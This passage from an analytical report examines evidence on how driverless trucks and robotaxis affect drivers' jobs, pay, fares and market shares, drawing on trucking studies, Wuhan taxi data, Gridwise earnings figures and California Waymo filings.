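Two of the scenarios tested fall between 10% and 94%. Including the rest of the country from April to September, when snow is less likely, raised the share of hours to more than half. Including every trip of over 500 miles year-round added another third of the hours.

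The 94% figure is high partly because the researchers' formula includes the ten-hour rests that drivers take on long trips but leaves out loading, waiting and paperwork. The next table shows the share of hours a machine would take over under different counting methods. The 500-mile load is the one described above, and the 1,000-mile load has the same local work at each end.

| Hours counted | 500-mile load | 1,000-mile load |
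|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 82% | 90% |
| Driving and overnight rest, as in the study | 82% | 94% |
| Driving, loading, waiting and paperwork | 60% | 76% |

The last row is the best guide to how much work would be left for people. The 94% is closer to the share of a long-haul driver's trip time that would no longer need anyone on board.

The researchers converted hours into jobs by multiplying their percentages by other people's estimates of the number of long-haul drivers, which range from about 300,000 to 550,000. Their figure of more than 500,000 jobs is 94% of the highest estimate. The same percentage of Viscelli's 294,000 drivers is about 276,000. The two studies therefore differ much more in their counts of long-haul drivers than in their estimates of what a fully capable driverless truck could do. The shipment data also cover specialised freight and companies that haul their own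 goods, both of which Viscelli left out.

The Michigan work adds most through its regional result, because Viscelli's total has no weather or regional limit. Ten per cent of 300,000 to 550,000 drivers is 30,000 to 55,000. That may be somewhat low even for trucks confined to the South, because it counts only trips that begin and end there. A driverless truck could carry a Chicago-bound load from Texas to the edge of the region, where a human driver would take over. The seasonal result is probably too high in practice, since a carrier that automated its northern routes only in summer would have to find drivers again every October.

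The researchers also doubted that local work could make up for the lost highway work. They calculated that even if cheaper trucking increased freight by 50%, the extra driving off the highway would offset only about five of the 94 percentage points. This is a fair reply to developers who promise that hubs will create as many jobs as they eliminate, but it also counts only driving, so it understates local work. In the 500-mile example, local drivers spend two hours driving and four on other tasks. Viscelli's more hopeful total overstates the jobs gained from automation, because it includes delivery jobs that online shopping would create without driverless trucks.

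### What transfer hubs would save

Hubs add two trailer swaps and usually a detour, so they make sense only if the highway part gets much cheaper. In *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck (2021) of Georgia Tech tested this on real orders from Ryder, one of North America's largest logistics companies, which helped pay for the work. They scheduled 437 of one week's orders in seven southeastern states through 17 hubs with 50 driverless trucks. Costs fell by 27%, or by 40% with 30 hubs and cheaper driverless miles.

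*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024) is a later, national version, with 6,842 loads over four weeks and 100 hubs at truck stops near clusters of customers. A computer model assigns each load either to a human driver for a direct trip or to the hubs, then orders the driverless trips to keep empty miles low. The study assumes that a driverless mile costs 25% or 40% less than one with a driver. Total savings ranged from 20%, with 50 driverless trucks and the 25% discount, to 37%, with 250 trucks and the 40% discount.

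With 100 driverless trucks and the smaller discount, 4,828 of the loads went through hubs. This cut the human driving for each of these loads from an average of 536 miles, including the trip back, to 113 miles, with driverless trucks covering another 334 miles. Across all loads, including those that stayed with human drivers, the distance people drove fell by 62%.

The whole operation cost 25.2% less. Cheaper miles, mainly due to labour savings, accounted for 12.2 percentage points of this, and driving fewer miles accounted for the other 13.0. A driverless truck can run through the night and doesn't have to return to base, so it can go on to the nearest waiting load, while a human driver in the simulation returns to base empty. In the southeastern study, this flexibility would have saved 10% even if driverless miles had cost as much as ordinary ones.

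But the researchers chose only loads for which Ryder's trucks came back empty. In the southeastern data, these loads made up 24% of orders and 53% of empty miles, so they were unusually good candidates for automation. In the national study, the average load sent through hubs travelled about 268 miles one way. If the truck already had a paying load for the return, a human driver would need to drive only those 268 miles. The hub route would cost the equivalent of about 291 miles, even if the driverless trucks never ran empty. On a 1,000-mile load with similar local trips, the hubs would save about 16%. The simulations are therefore good evidence for automating long trips and trips with empty returns, but they don't support the same savings for all of a carrier's freight.

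They also omit the cost of building and staffing the hubs. Lee and colleagues allowed half an hour to load or unload a driverless truck at a hub, and found that raising this to two hours for extra inspections made little difference to the savings. That result accounts for the truck's time but not the inspectors' wages. In the 500-mile example, two hours of work at each hub would bring the total hours worked by people to ten, only a third less than today.

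Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck found that hubs often had too little work to keep their local drivers busy all week, and suggested outsourcing the drivers' trips or combining them with other local work. Outsourcing could easily lead to the badly paid contract jobs that Viscelli feared.

Regional limits reduce the savings but don't eliminate them. When Lee and colleagues limited each driverless truck to picking up loads in one state, costs still fell by 13 to 21%. With only ten trucks, the model placed nearly all of them in the East, where Ryder's loads were densest. But developers have begun in the South and Southwest, where the weather is better and the rules are looser.

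### What the trucks did in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks regularly delivering freight in Texas, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso*. The software did all the driving, but Aurora had put an observer back in the cab because the truck maker Paccar had asked for one. In February 2026 the company tripled its network to ten routes. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that one of them, from Fort Worth to Phoenix, is about 1,000 miles long, too far for a lone driver to go without a long rest.

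That route was supposed to show the benefit of running without breaks. But Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) raised the question of whether the limits on a lone driver's hours would also apply to the observer. If they did, the truck would have to stop or carry two observers, and the carrier would save neither time nor labour.

In July, Aurora began using a new generation of trucks with no one behind the wheel (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). The trucks started between Dallas and Houston, a distance of about 240 miles that a human driver can cover in half a shift, and Aurora planned to use them on all ten routes. The service is good evidence that software can do the highway driving, but the Dallas–Houston route is too short to show how much a carrier gains from trucks that don't need to rest.

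Weather restricts driverless trucks less than it used to. Late in 2025 Aurora was still testing whether its trucks could run without a driver in rain, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The software it released in February handles a wider range of bad weather, and its newer hardware cleans the sensors more thoroughly so that the trucks can run in harsher conditions. But all ten routes are in the Sun Belt, so they provide little evidence about how the trucks would perform in a northern winter.

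Expansion has also stayed mostly in the South. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. California's first permits allow only testing. Current operations therefore fit the Michigan study's 10% case, and ten routes cover only a small part of it.

Direct delivery is the biggest departure from what Viscelli expected. Most of the people he interviewed in 2018 thought reliable driving on local streets was decades away, though he expected some trucks to run directly between warehouses close to the highway. Aurora built terminals that work much like transfer hubs, the first in Palmer, south of Dallas. By February 2026 it was preparing to serve customers' own sites as well, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. Another developer, Waabi, already describes direct delivery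 as its business model. Urtasun and Ron (2025), in *Waabi unlocks direct-to-customer model with surface street driving capabilities*, argue that trucks confined to highways can't meet all of shippers' needs. Waabi has a commercial interest in this claim, but the Georgia Tech results support it for shorter trips, where the local legs and the detour to a hub cancel out much of the saving.

If a driverless truck made the whole 500-mile trip in the example, it would need no local drivers at either end and no hub workers. People would still have to inspect and refuel the truck, and do about four hours of waiting, loading and paperwork. Warehouse staff could do much of this between other tasks instead of waiting with the truck, though large shippers can probably arrange that more easily than small ones. Direct delivery would therefore eliminate many of the local jobs that Viscelli expected hubs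 to create.

In an early example from the oilfields, the haulage company Detmar contracted for 30 of Aurora's trucks to carry sand in the Permian Basin for up to 20 hours a day each, with one of the first routes running between customers' sites, according to the oil-industry journal JPT. At 20 hours a day, a truck would be in use for 140 hours a week, while a driver may work at most 60 hours in seven days. The other four hours of the day have to cover refuelling, inspection and repairs. Viscelli did not count sand hauling among his four groups, which is another reason not to treat 294,000 as a maximum.

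Breakdowns are less of an obstacle than they may seem, because a driverless truck could call for help as drivers do now. The Michigan researchers interviewed five truck drivers, who said they rarely made significant repairs themselves. They called their company, which sent a mechanic or booked the truck into a workshop. Someone would still have to notice a loose load or a damaged trailer. The drivers saw no major barrier to automating highway trips, but they named bad weather, missing lane markings and lost satellite signals as problems. Five people can't represent the whole occupation, but they had little reason to exaggerate how easily a machine could replace them.

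### What would raise or lower the estimates

A full winter of reliable service on northern highways with no one in the cab would be the strongest reason to move from the 10% estimate towards 94%. If carriers still had to keep human drivers ready for every storm, far fewer jobs would disappear than the number of automated miles suggests. Telling these two cases apart would require good records of cancelled and delayed trips, not just total driverless miles.

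The number of hours each truck runs per day would show whether skipping rest breaks produces a real gain on routes of more than about 600 miles. Running twenty hours a day on public highways without an observer would support the larger savings in the simulations. Long inspection stops, or waits for trailers that local drivers deliver only during the day, would reduce those savings.

The effect on local jobs depends largely on the share of driverless loads that go directly to customers. A high share would undermine Viscelli's forecast of more than 100,000 hub jobs. It would also threaten the jobs of drivers whom neither study counts as long-haul, such as those who make regular 100-mile trips between a company's own warehouses. If direct delivery stayed limited to a few large sites, more local work would survive, and pay would be a bigger concern than the number of jobs.

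The number of long-haul drivers is also uncertain. Assuming full deployment in all weather, the highest estimate implies about 235,000 more jobs exposed to automation than the lowest. A reliable count of drivers by distance and type of freight would remove much of that uncertainty.

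## What has happened to taxi and ride-hail drivers where robotaxis operate

In a few cities, robotaxis now carry enough passengers for researchers to look for an effect on human drivers' pay. Before tips and bonuses, a ride-hail driver's hourly earnings equal the price the rider pays, times the driver's share of that price, times the number of trips per hour. At $20 a ride, a 75% share and two trips an hour, a driver makes $30 an hour. If price, share and trips each fell 5%, the driver would make about $25.70.

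If robotaxi rides are cheap, platforms may have to lower fares to compete. A platform can then take a smaller share of each fare to keep its drivers, or a larger one if they have no better work available. Robotaxis also take riders from drivers, who then wait longer between trips, although some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. If some drivers quit, those who stay get more trips each, so hourly earnings can recover while the total amount of work for drivers keeps shrinking.

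### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

The clearest estimate of a loss comes from Wuhan, a city of 14 million people in central China. The technology firm Baidu began running its Apollo Go robotaxis there on a large scale in May 2024, as Sun, Jing and colleagues note in *技术革新对出租车司机职业的冲击*. It had more than 500 cars in the city that summer and discounted its fares heavily. A trip of almost ten kilometres cost about 14 yuan ($1.93), roughly a third of the price of a premium Didi ride, according to Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024).

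Yu et al. collected over 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers' incomes and estimated that Apollo Go's arrival cut those incomes by an average of 10.9% in the short run. They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the affected group's income and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that the new service didn't affect.

This method removes the effects of anything that affects both groups equally. This matters in China, where the number of registered ride-hail drivers rose from 4.4 million to 7 million in two years, according to Khaleej Times' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace and passengers*. The method can't remove the effects of a change that happened only in Wuhan, such as unusually fast growth in the city's ride-hail fleet.

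The 10.9% loss is surprisingly large for such a small service. Apollo Go provided 3,900 rides a day in Wuhan in 2024, while the city's ride-hailing platforms provided 388,000, according to *Social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment*. The city also had about 24,000 cab drivers. If each made 15 trips a day, a 10.9% loss would be about 39,000 daily trips, ten times as many as the robotaxis provided. Even the 16,800 daily rides that Apollo Go was expected to reach by the end of the year would account for less than half of that loss.

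Fixed costs could explain some of the gap if the incomes are net of costs. A driver who takes in 500 yuan a day and pays 250 for the car and energy loses 11% of what is left when fares fall by 5.5%. Apollo Go's discounts may also have pushed ride-hailing platforms to cut their own fares, which would draw riders away from taxis. But lost rides alone can't account for a 10.9% fall across the city. The study is good evidence that some taxi drivers lost income, but a poor guide to how much income drivers elsewhere would lose to a robotaxi fleet of a given size.

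Yu et al. also surveyed taxi drivers and found that robotaxis had lengthened their working hours, increased stress, reduced job satisfaction and encouraged them to look for other work. Longer hours would mean that hourly income fell more than daily income. If drivers worked 5% longer for 10.9% less, for example, their hourly income fell by about 15%. But the survey relies on drivers' own views of the cause, and not every driver blamed the robotaxis. Fortune reported that some Wuhan drivers weren't worried about them, at least while their numbers stayed at the level of the time.

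After about a hundred robotaxis went out of control in Wuhan in 2026, China suspended robotaxi permits for several months and restored them by July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). ChinaTechNews' *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, describes drivers getting work back while the fleet was off the road. If Apollo Go cost taxi drivers a tenth of their income, their takings should have risen during the suspension and should fall again as the cars return. This would be a better test than the launch, because few other causes would stop and restart on the same dates.

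Elsewhere in China, drivers were already struggling when robotaxis were still too few to take many of their rides. Ride-hail cars averaged 13.45 rides a day in Guangzhou and 13.01 in Shenzhen, below the 18 to 20 needed to break even, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉Cybercab成本0.84元每公里逼近中国网约车司机保本线* (2026). About 108,300 drivers work in Guangzhou on an average day, according to Huxiu's *广州Robotaxi实现单车盈利，网约车司机就业替代与政策应对议题升温* (2026), so they provide roughly 1.46 million rides a day. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each giving 23 rides a day, would take less than 2% of those rides.

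Chinese drivers would find even a small further loss hard to absorb. Huxiu cites a survey of more than 5,400 ride-hail drivers in 13 provinces, whose average age was 39.8. It found that 77% had started driving after losing a job and 62.8% were the only working member of their household.

### Hourly pay in American cities

Most of the American evidence comes from Gridwise, whose app tracks drivers' work across several platforms. Gridwise has published three comparisons of robotaxi cities with the country as a whole. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* describe the first two, and the third is Gridwise's own *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The last column of the table shows the relative change in the platform fee rate, so a fall from 20% of the fare to 10% would appear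 as −50%.

| | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Platform fee rate, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | — | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | — | — | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

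In the first comparison, hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities while rising slightly nationwide. But a loss of riders doesn't explain these falls well. The share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger rose by 1.3% in Austin and 1.4% in Phoenix, yet they made less per hour. In San Francisco that share fell by 3.1%, only slightly more than the 2.9% fall nationwide. Only Los Angeles, with a fall of 8.6%, looks like a city where drivers were short of riders. Hourly pay also fell more in Austin, which had only about 100 Waymo cars at the time, than in Phoenix, which already had about 200 the year before.

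Part of the explanation is that platforms were cutting incentives, the extra payments they use to get drivers on the road. Incentives per trip fell by 47.1% nationwide and by more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to The Rideshare Guy, a site for drivers, platforms can make such cuts when they have plenty of drivers. Robotaxis could contribute to such a surplus, but so could more people signing up to drive.

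The second comparison includes a more direct sign of lost riders. In the last quarter of 2025, trips per hour were down 5.3% in the robotaxi cities, compared with 2.6% nationwide. In Los Angeles they were down nearly 10%, but hourly pay fell only 3.7%, so drivers there must have made about 7% more per trip. Longer trips, higher fares or drivers getting a larger share of the fare could each explain the increase.

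By mid-2026 the median fee that platforms kept from each fare had fallen from $2.61 to $2.25 across the five robotaxi cities, while nationwide it had risen from $2.97 to $3.54. Gridwise also found that extra payments to drivers in these cities rose by $0.70 a trip, as incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18 and bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43. Bonuses often go to drivers who complete many trips, so part-time drivers may have gained little.

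Drivers in Los Angeles got almost no relief from lower fees. Using Gridwise data, Tidmarsh (2026) reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that they had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

### What San Francisco's lower fees were worth

San Francisco's drivers seem to have done much better. The median platform fee rate fell from 19.0% to 10.2% in two years, while the median price of a ride stayed at $16.95. If the driver gets everything the platform doesn't keep, the driver's share of that fare rose from $13.73 to $15.22, or by about 11%. A driver could then complete about 10% fewer trips per hour and still earn the same hourly amount.

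In practice, insurance and other outside charges also come out of the fare. Drivers' starting pay is therefore lower, and the same cut in the fee raises that pay by a slightly larger percentage.

Gridwise also found that San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose by 16%, more than the lower fee alone can explain. The remaining 5% or so could come from bonuses, more trips per hour or longer hours. Longer hours are probably part of it, because hourly pay fell by 6.9% in the year to July 2025. If hours had not changed, hourly pay would have had to rise by about 25% in the following year for earnings to finish 16% higher. The 16% is therefore weak evidence that drivers earn more per hour than they did in 2024.

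Better pay per trip might not last either. In January 2024, Seattle set minimum pay for app-based delivery work. Base pay per delivery doubled, but tips fell, workers got fewer deliveries, and their monthly earnings didn't rise, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*, which summarises a study based on Gridwise's records. The same could happen in San Francisco if a larger share of the fare attracts more drivers to compete for the same rides.

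### Drivers who quit

Average earnings include only people who are still driving, so the average can rise when low earners quit. Suppose a city has 50 part-time drivers who make $2,000 a quarter and 50 full-time drivers who make $10,000. The average is $6,000. If 20 part-timers quit and the other drivers earn the same as before, the average rises 17% to $7,000, even though no driver is better off and drivers as a group earn $40,000 less. This effect could account for all of San Francisco's 16% gain. The average could also fall if the most productive drivers were the first to find better work.

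Departures also raise the earnings of drivers who stay. If 1,000 drivers complete 2,000 trips an hour and robotaxis take 200 of them, each driver goes from 2 trips an hour to 1.8. If 100 drivers then quit, the other 900 are back to 2 and their hourly pay recovers, although a tenth of the work has gone. Stable hourly pay is therefore poor evidence that robotaxis have done no harm. The number of drivers and their total hours are a better guide in the long run.

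Drivers who leave may find other work. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reported that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Gridwise's averages for drivers no longer include these people, so they don't show whether their earnings rose or fell.

Official figures for San Francisco show no early collapse in taxi work. The number of people working for taxi and limousine firms grew by 7% in 2024 and their total pay by 14%, according to *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025), so average pay rose by 6–7%. In November 2025, city figures showed about as many regular taxi trips as the year before, even though Waymo may by then have had more than a fifth of the ride-hail market.

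One explanation is that robotaxis attracted new riders, including residents who would otherwise have used their own cars. Waymo was also perhaps 20 to 40% more expensive than Uber or Lyft, so it put little pressure on their fares. That fits Gridwise's finding that the median fare did not change.

But the employment figures leave out most of the people at risk, including self-employed Uber and Lyft drivers, who compete most directly with Waymo. They also cover a year when robotaxis were still scarce.

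### Other explanations for the changes

Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. Robotaxi companies began in large, mostly warm cities with many ride-hail customers, where pay and fees might have moved differently from the national average even without robotaxis. A fall in tourism, a change in local insurance costs or competition between Uber and Lyft for drivers would also affect the figures.

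Pay also fell in many cities without robotaxis. Average hourly earnings from rides and deliveries fell 2% in 2025, from $17.41 to $17.06, according to data from Solo, another app for gig workers, cited in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Pay fell in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas, most of which had no robotaxi service of any size, and rose in Atlanta, which had one.

Solo and Gridwise disagree even on the national trend. Gridwise found that hourly pay rose by 1.8% in the year to the end of 2025, which differs from Solo's figure by almost four percentage points. Solo's figures include delivery work, which may explain some of the difference. But the gap is as large as the fall Gridwise found in Los Angeles and much larger than the fall in Phoenix, so small changes in a single city deserve little weight.

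Lower platform fees may also have other causes. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines Lyft's promise that drivers will get a minimum share of what riders pay. As Lyft extended the promise to successive groups of drivers, the promise affected how they worked, and Lyft's hourly revenue from them rose by at least 10.5%. A platform can therefore have good reason to leave drivers more of the fare even without competition from robotaxis.

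Lyft's promise doesn't explain why fees fell in all five robotaxi cities while rising nationwide. Competition from robotaxis is a plausible reason, and San Francisco, with the largest Waymo fleet, had the largest fall. But Los Angeles has the second-largest fleet and had the smallest fall. Atlanta had the second-largest fall, even though Waymo's cars there are available only through Uber's app, so Uber isn't losing riders to a separate Waymo service. Lyft might have cut its fees in Atlanta to compete with Uber's driverless rides, but Gridwise's figures don't show which platform's fees fell.

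### What drivers say in Austin and Atlanta

The Rideshare Guy interviewed veteran drivers in Austin in 2025, and some said their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40% in a year. Almost all of them dated the change to Waymo's arrival. Gridwise found that average hourly pay in Austin fell by only 5.3% over a similar period.

Both could be true. A driver who makes 5% less per hour and works 30% fewer hours, because the app offers too few good trips, earns about a third less. Waymo also covered only part of the city, so drivers who used to work there could lose far more than the average. But robotaxis alone can hardly have cost most of Austin's drivers a third of their income. At 24 rides per car per day, about the rate in California in September 2026, the city's 100 or so Waymo cars would have provided 2,400 rides a day, as many as 150 people driving eight hours each at two trips an hour. Even at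 the higher rate that Truslow and Higgins reported for Austin, about 36 rides per car, the cars would have done the work of only 225 people.

In Atlanta, drivers have turned their complaints into an organised campaign. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its drivers have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's service began in June 2025, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). Drivers held a rally in July 2026 and circulated a petition for regulation of Waymo's cars (95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta*, 2026).

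The union's evidence is thin. Its representative Liza Ramsey said it hadn't collected hard data and relied on screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*. Drivers are probably more likely to post a screenshot after a bad week. Landymore also reports that Waymo drove 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta over about 14 months. Even if every mile carried a passenger and rides averaged five miles, that would be about 2,500 rides a day, or the work of roughly 160 full-time drivers.

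The averages for Atlanta look better than the drivers' accounts. Solo found that hourly pay rose there in 2025, and Gridwise found that the platform fee rate fell from 18.4% to 13.1%, which would raise a driver's earnings from an unchanged fare by about 6%. The drivers could still be right, because longer waits could cancel out the gain, and in Atlanta, as in Austin, a few districts could account for most of the loss.

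### Records that would settle the question

Uber and Lyft already have most of the information needed to measure how robotaxis affect their drivers. Their records show when each driver logs on, how long the driver waits, where each trip begins, what the rider pays and what the driver gets. Waymo expands its service area in steps, so researchers could compare drivers who usually work just inside a new boundary with drivers who usually work just outside it, before and after the expansion. Both groups would face the same local economy and insurance costs. Some drivers would move across the boundary to avoid the robotaxis, so the researchers would have to group drivers by where they worked before the expansion.

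The same records would show whether robotaxis affect fares, drivers' shares or trips per hour. They would have to cover all the platforms, because a driver who switches from Uber to Lyft would otherwise appear to have quit. Researchers would also need drivers' costs, since a driver who travels further between trips can take in the same amount but keep less of it.

California could also break down the statewide ride totals that Hubbard used. Comparing robotaxi rides with human-driven rides by district and hour would show how many riders switched and how many were new. Researchers could then use tax records to track the drivers who left, as census records were used to track telephone operators, because the platforms' data don't show whether a former driver has a better job or no job.

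## Prices, costs and market shares where robotaxis and human drivers compete

San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet, is the best place to see how robotaxis compete with Uber and Lyft. Private data firms have estimated fares, waiting times and market shares there, and California publishes Waymo's rides and miles for the whole state.

### Fares and waiting times

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, has published two studies of the San Francisco market. The first used hour-by-hour data from nearly 90,000 rides, according to *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. The second covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). The later fares and wait times in the table come from The Rideshare Guy, and the April fares are calculated from the percentage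 changes it reports.

| | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Average wait in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.60 | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.46 | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla, with a human driver | — | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo rides cost 31% more than Uber rides in April and about 13% more by the end of the year. Nearly three-quarters of that change came from Uber's higher fares. Gridwise found no change in San Francisco's median fare between mid-2024 and mid-2026, so some of the rise in Uber's fares may be due to the holiday season and the addition of the South Bay. If these fares exclude tips, a 13% tip to an Uber driver would close the gap.

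Tesla's low fare is weak evidence of what driverless rides cost, because a human safety driver still travels in the car, as Obi (2026) noted. Zoox's driverless rides could cost more than Uber's, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

In the model by Noh and colleagues, the platform often wins more riders despite higher fares, because it offers shorter waits. In San Francisco, Waymo charges more and has longer waits, yet it has won a large share of the market. Some riders must therefore value the driverless ride itself, an advantage for the integrated firm that a model based on fares and waits leaves out.

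That preference may be weaker elsewhere. Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) estimated that robotaxi rides cost at least 15% more than UberX, its standard service, in San Francisco but about 20% less in Los Angeles. Even so, it estimated that robotaxis in Los Angeles each gave about half as many rides as those in San Francisco. But Uber has an interest in making Waymo look weak outside San Francisco, and Truslow and Higgins found almost equal numbers in the two cities in mid-2025.

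Uber also argues that Waymo leaves a lot of demand unmet at busy times. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of its 3.9 million ride requests in California in the last quarter of 2025. But people who see a long wait in Waymo's app may book an Uber without requesting a Waymo, so the share of demand it left unmet is probably larger than 4.5%.

### Market shares

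Two firms have estimated shares of San Francisco's ride-hailing market from consumers' spending. YipitData uses emailed receipts, and its figures cover the value of paid rides within Waymo's operating zone, as BOND notes. This excludes airport trips, as Donnelly explains in *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025). Earnest Analytics uses credit card spending in *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025).

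| Source and date | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YipitData, August 2023 | Launching | 66% | 34% |
| YipitData, late 2024 | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| Earnest Analytics, end of 2023 | About 2% | 63% | 35% |
| Earnest Analytics, January 2025 | Over 14% | Under 55% | 31% |

The area counted probably explains much of the difference between 22% and 14%, since Waymo provides no rides outside its zone. By June 2025, YipitData's figure for Waymo's share of spending had reached 27%, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Because Waymo's fares were higher, that would have been about 22% of rides.

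Austin has no comparable estimate. CleanTechnica (2025) cited YipitData's finding that Waymo's start there was more than 80% faster than in San Francisco, but that doesn't show its market share. Robotaxis still have a tiny share of the market worldwide. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that robotaxis provided hundreds of thousands of trips a week, compared with about 300 million on Uber.

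### Did Waymo take rides or create them?

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer rides. Uber's share of bookings in Waymo's zone fell from 66% to 55%, so the market had to grow by 20% for Uber's bookings to hold steady. For Lyft's to hold steady, the market had to grow by about 55%. If all of Waymo's bookings were new and total spending on human-driven rides didn't change, Uber's bookings would have risen by about 8% and Lyft's would have fallen by about 16%. On these figures, Lyft very probably lost business, but Uber may not have.

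Uber reported that growth in its San Francisco trips accelerated in 2025 and was faster than in the rest of the country. Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) linked faster growth in San Francisco and Los Angeles to lower insurance costs, which Uber was passing on to riders. These savings don't explain the growth in 2025, when Obi found Uber's fares rising, but a stronger local economy might.

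YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracked established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compared 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among the Waymo riders and 13.2% among the others. Total trips per rider, including Lyft and Waymo, rose from 22.8 to 25.3 among the Waymo riders and fell from 12.9 to 11.4 among the others.

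The comparison shows Uber losing almost no business to Waymo, but it could understate the loss if people tried Waymo when they were travelling more and would otherwise have taken those extra rides with Uber. The Waymo riders were also unusually heavy Uber users, so later adopters could behave differently. The fall in both groups doesn't contradict Uber's reported growth, because the panel leaves out new riders.

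Robotaxis have probably enlarged the market, but not enough to prevent losses for human drivers in some places. Tidmarsh reported that drivers' work and earnings fell in Los Angeles, which would be unlikely if none of Waymo's rides had replaced trips with human drivers. Uber could still gain from a larger market while each driver had fewer trips, if it also had more drivers.

### Empty miles in California

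The table combines monthly figures that Platform Aeronaut took from California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) files with Hubbard's account of the latest release.

| Quarter | Rides | Miles driven | Miles without a rider | Miles driven per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 2.68 million | 17.0 million | 43.8% | 6.4 |
| October–December 2025 | 3.75 million | 24.7 million | 43.8% | 6.6 |
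| January–March 2026 | 3.91 million | 26.4 million | 43.1% | 6.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 4.22 million | 28.1 million | 41.1% | 6.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 4.08 million | 33.3 million | 47.9% | 8.2 |

September was a record month, with 1.53 million rides, but July and August were weak. Waymo's cars drove about 5.2 million more miles in the third quarter than in the second, and about 4.4 million of those miles were empty.

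Empty miles raise the cost of each mile a passenger pays for. If a car costs $1 a mile to run and 41.1% of its miles are empty, each passenger mile costs $1 ÷ 0.589, or $1.70. If 47.9% are empty, it costs $1 ÷ 0.521, or $1.92, which is 13% more. The cost per ride rises more, by 22%, because the average ride also became longer.

The 13% figure is correct only if an empty mile costs as much as any other. A car that drives around instead of parking uses more electricity and wears out sooner, but the loan payment and the cost of depot space stay the same, so the real increase was probably smaller.

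Hubbard suggests three possible causes: a fleet that grew faster than demand, preparation for new areas, and cars that were badly spread out after a pause in freeway service. On 14 August, CPUC (2026) ruled on Waymo's request to serve more of Northern and Southern California, and the area in Waymo's filings has since grown from five counties to 18. If preparation is the main cause, the empty share should fall once those areas open. If the fleet has outgrown demand, doubling it will raise the empty share.

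*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of miles in conventional ride-hailing are also empty, so Waymo had roughly matched human drivers by the spring and then did worse. Waymo pays for its own empty miles, whereas Uber leaves that cost to its drivers.

The cars also stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard found the same rate in both quarters, 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, so miles driven without passengers add to this work too. The count may overstate how often the cars needed help, since Waymo has questioned in a filing whether stopped cars needed the assistance to proceed.

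### The freeway suspensions

Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and began to return at the end of July. Its California rides fell from about 330,000 a week in April to 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, 13% below April. They then rose to 357,000 in September. The timing suggests that the suspension contributed to the drop, but it probably wasn't the only cause, because rides stayed low in August even as the cars returned to freeways.

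Average trip length fell only slightly at first, from 3.95 miles in May to 3.89 in June. If riders had mainly given up long freeway trips, the average should have fallen more. Slower journeys may also have put off some riders on shorter trips.

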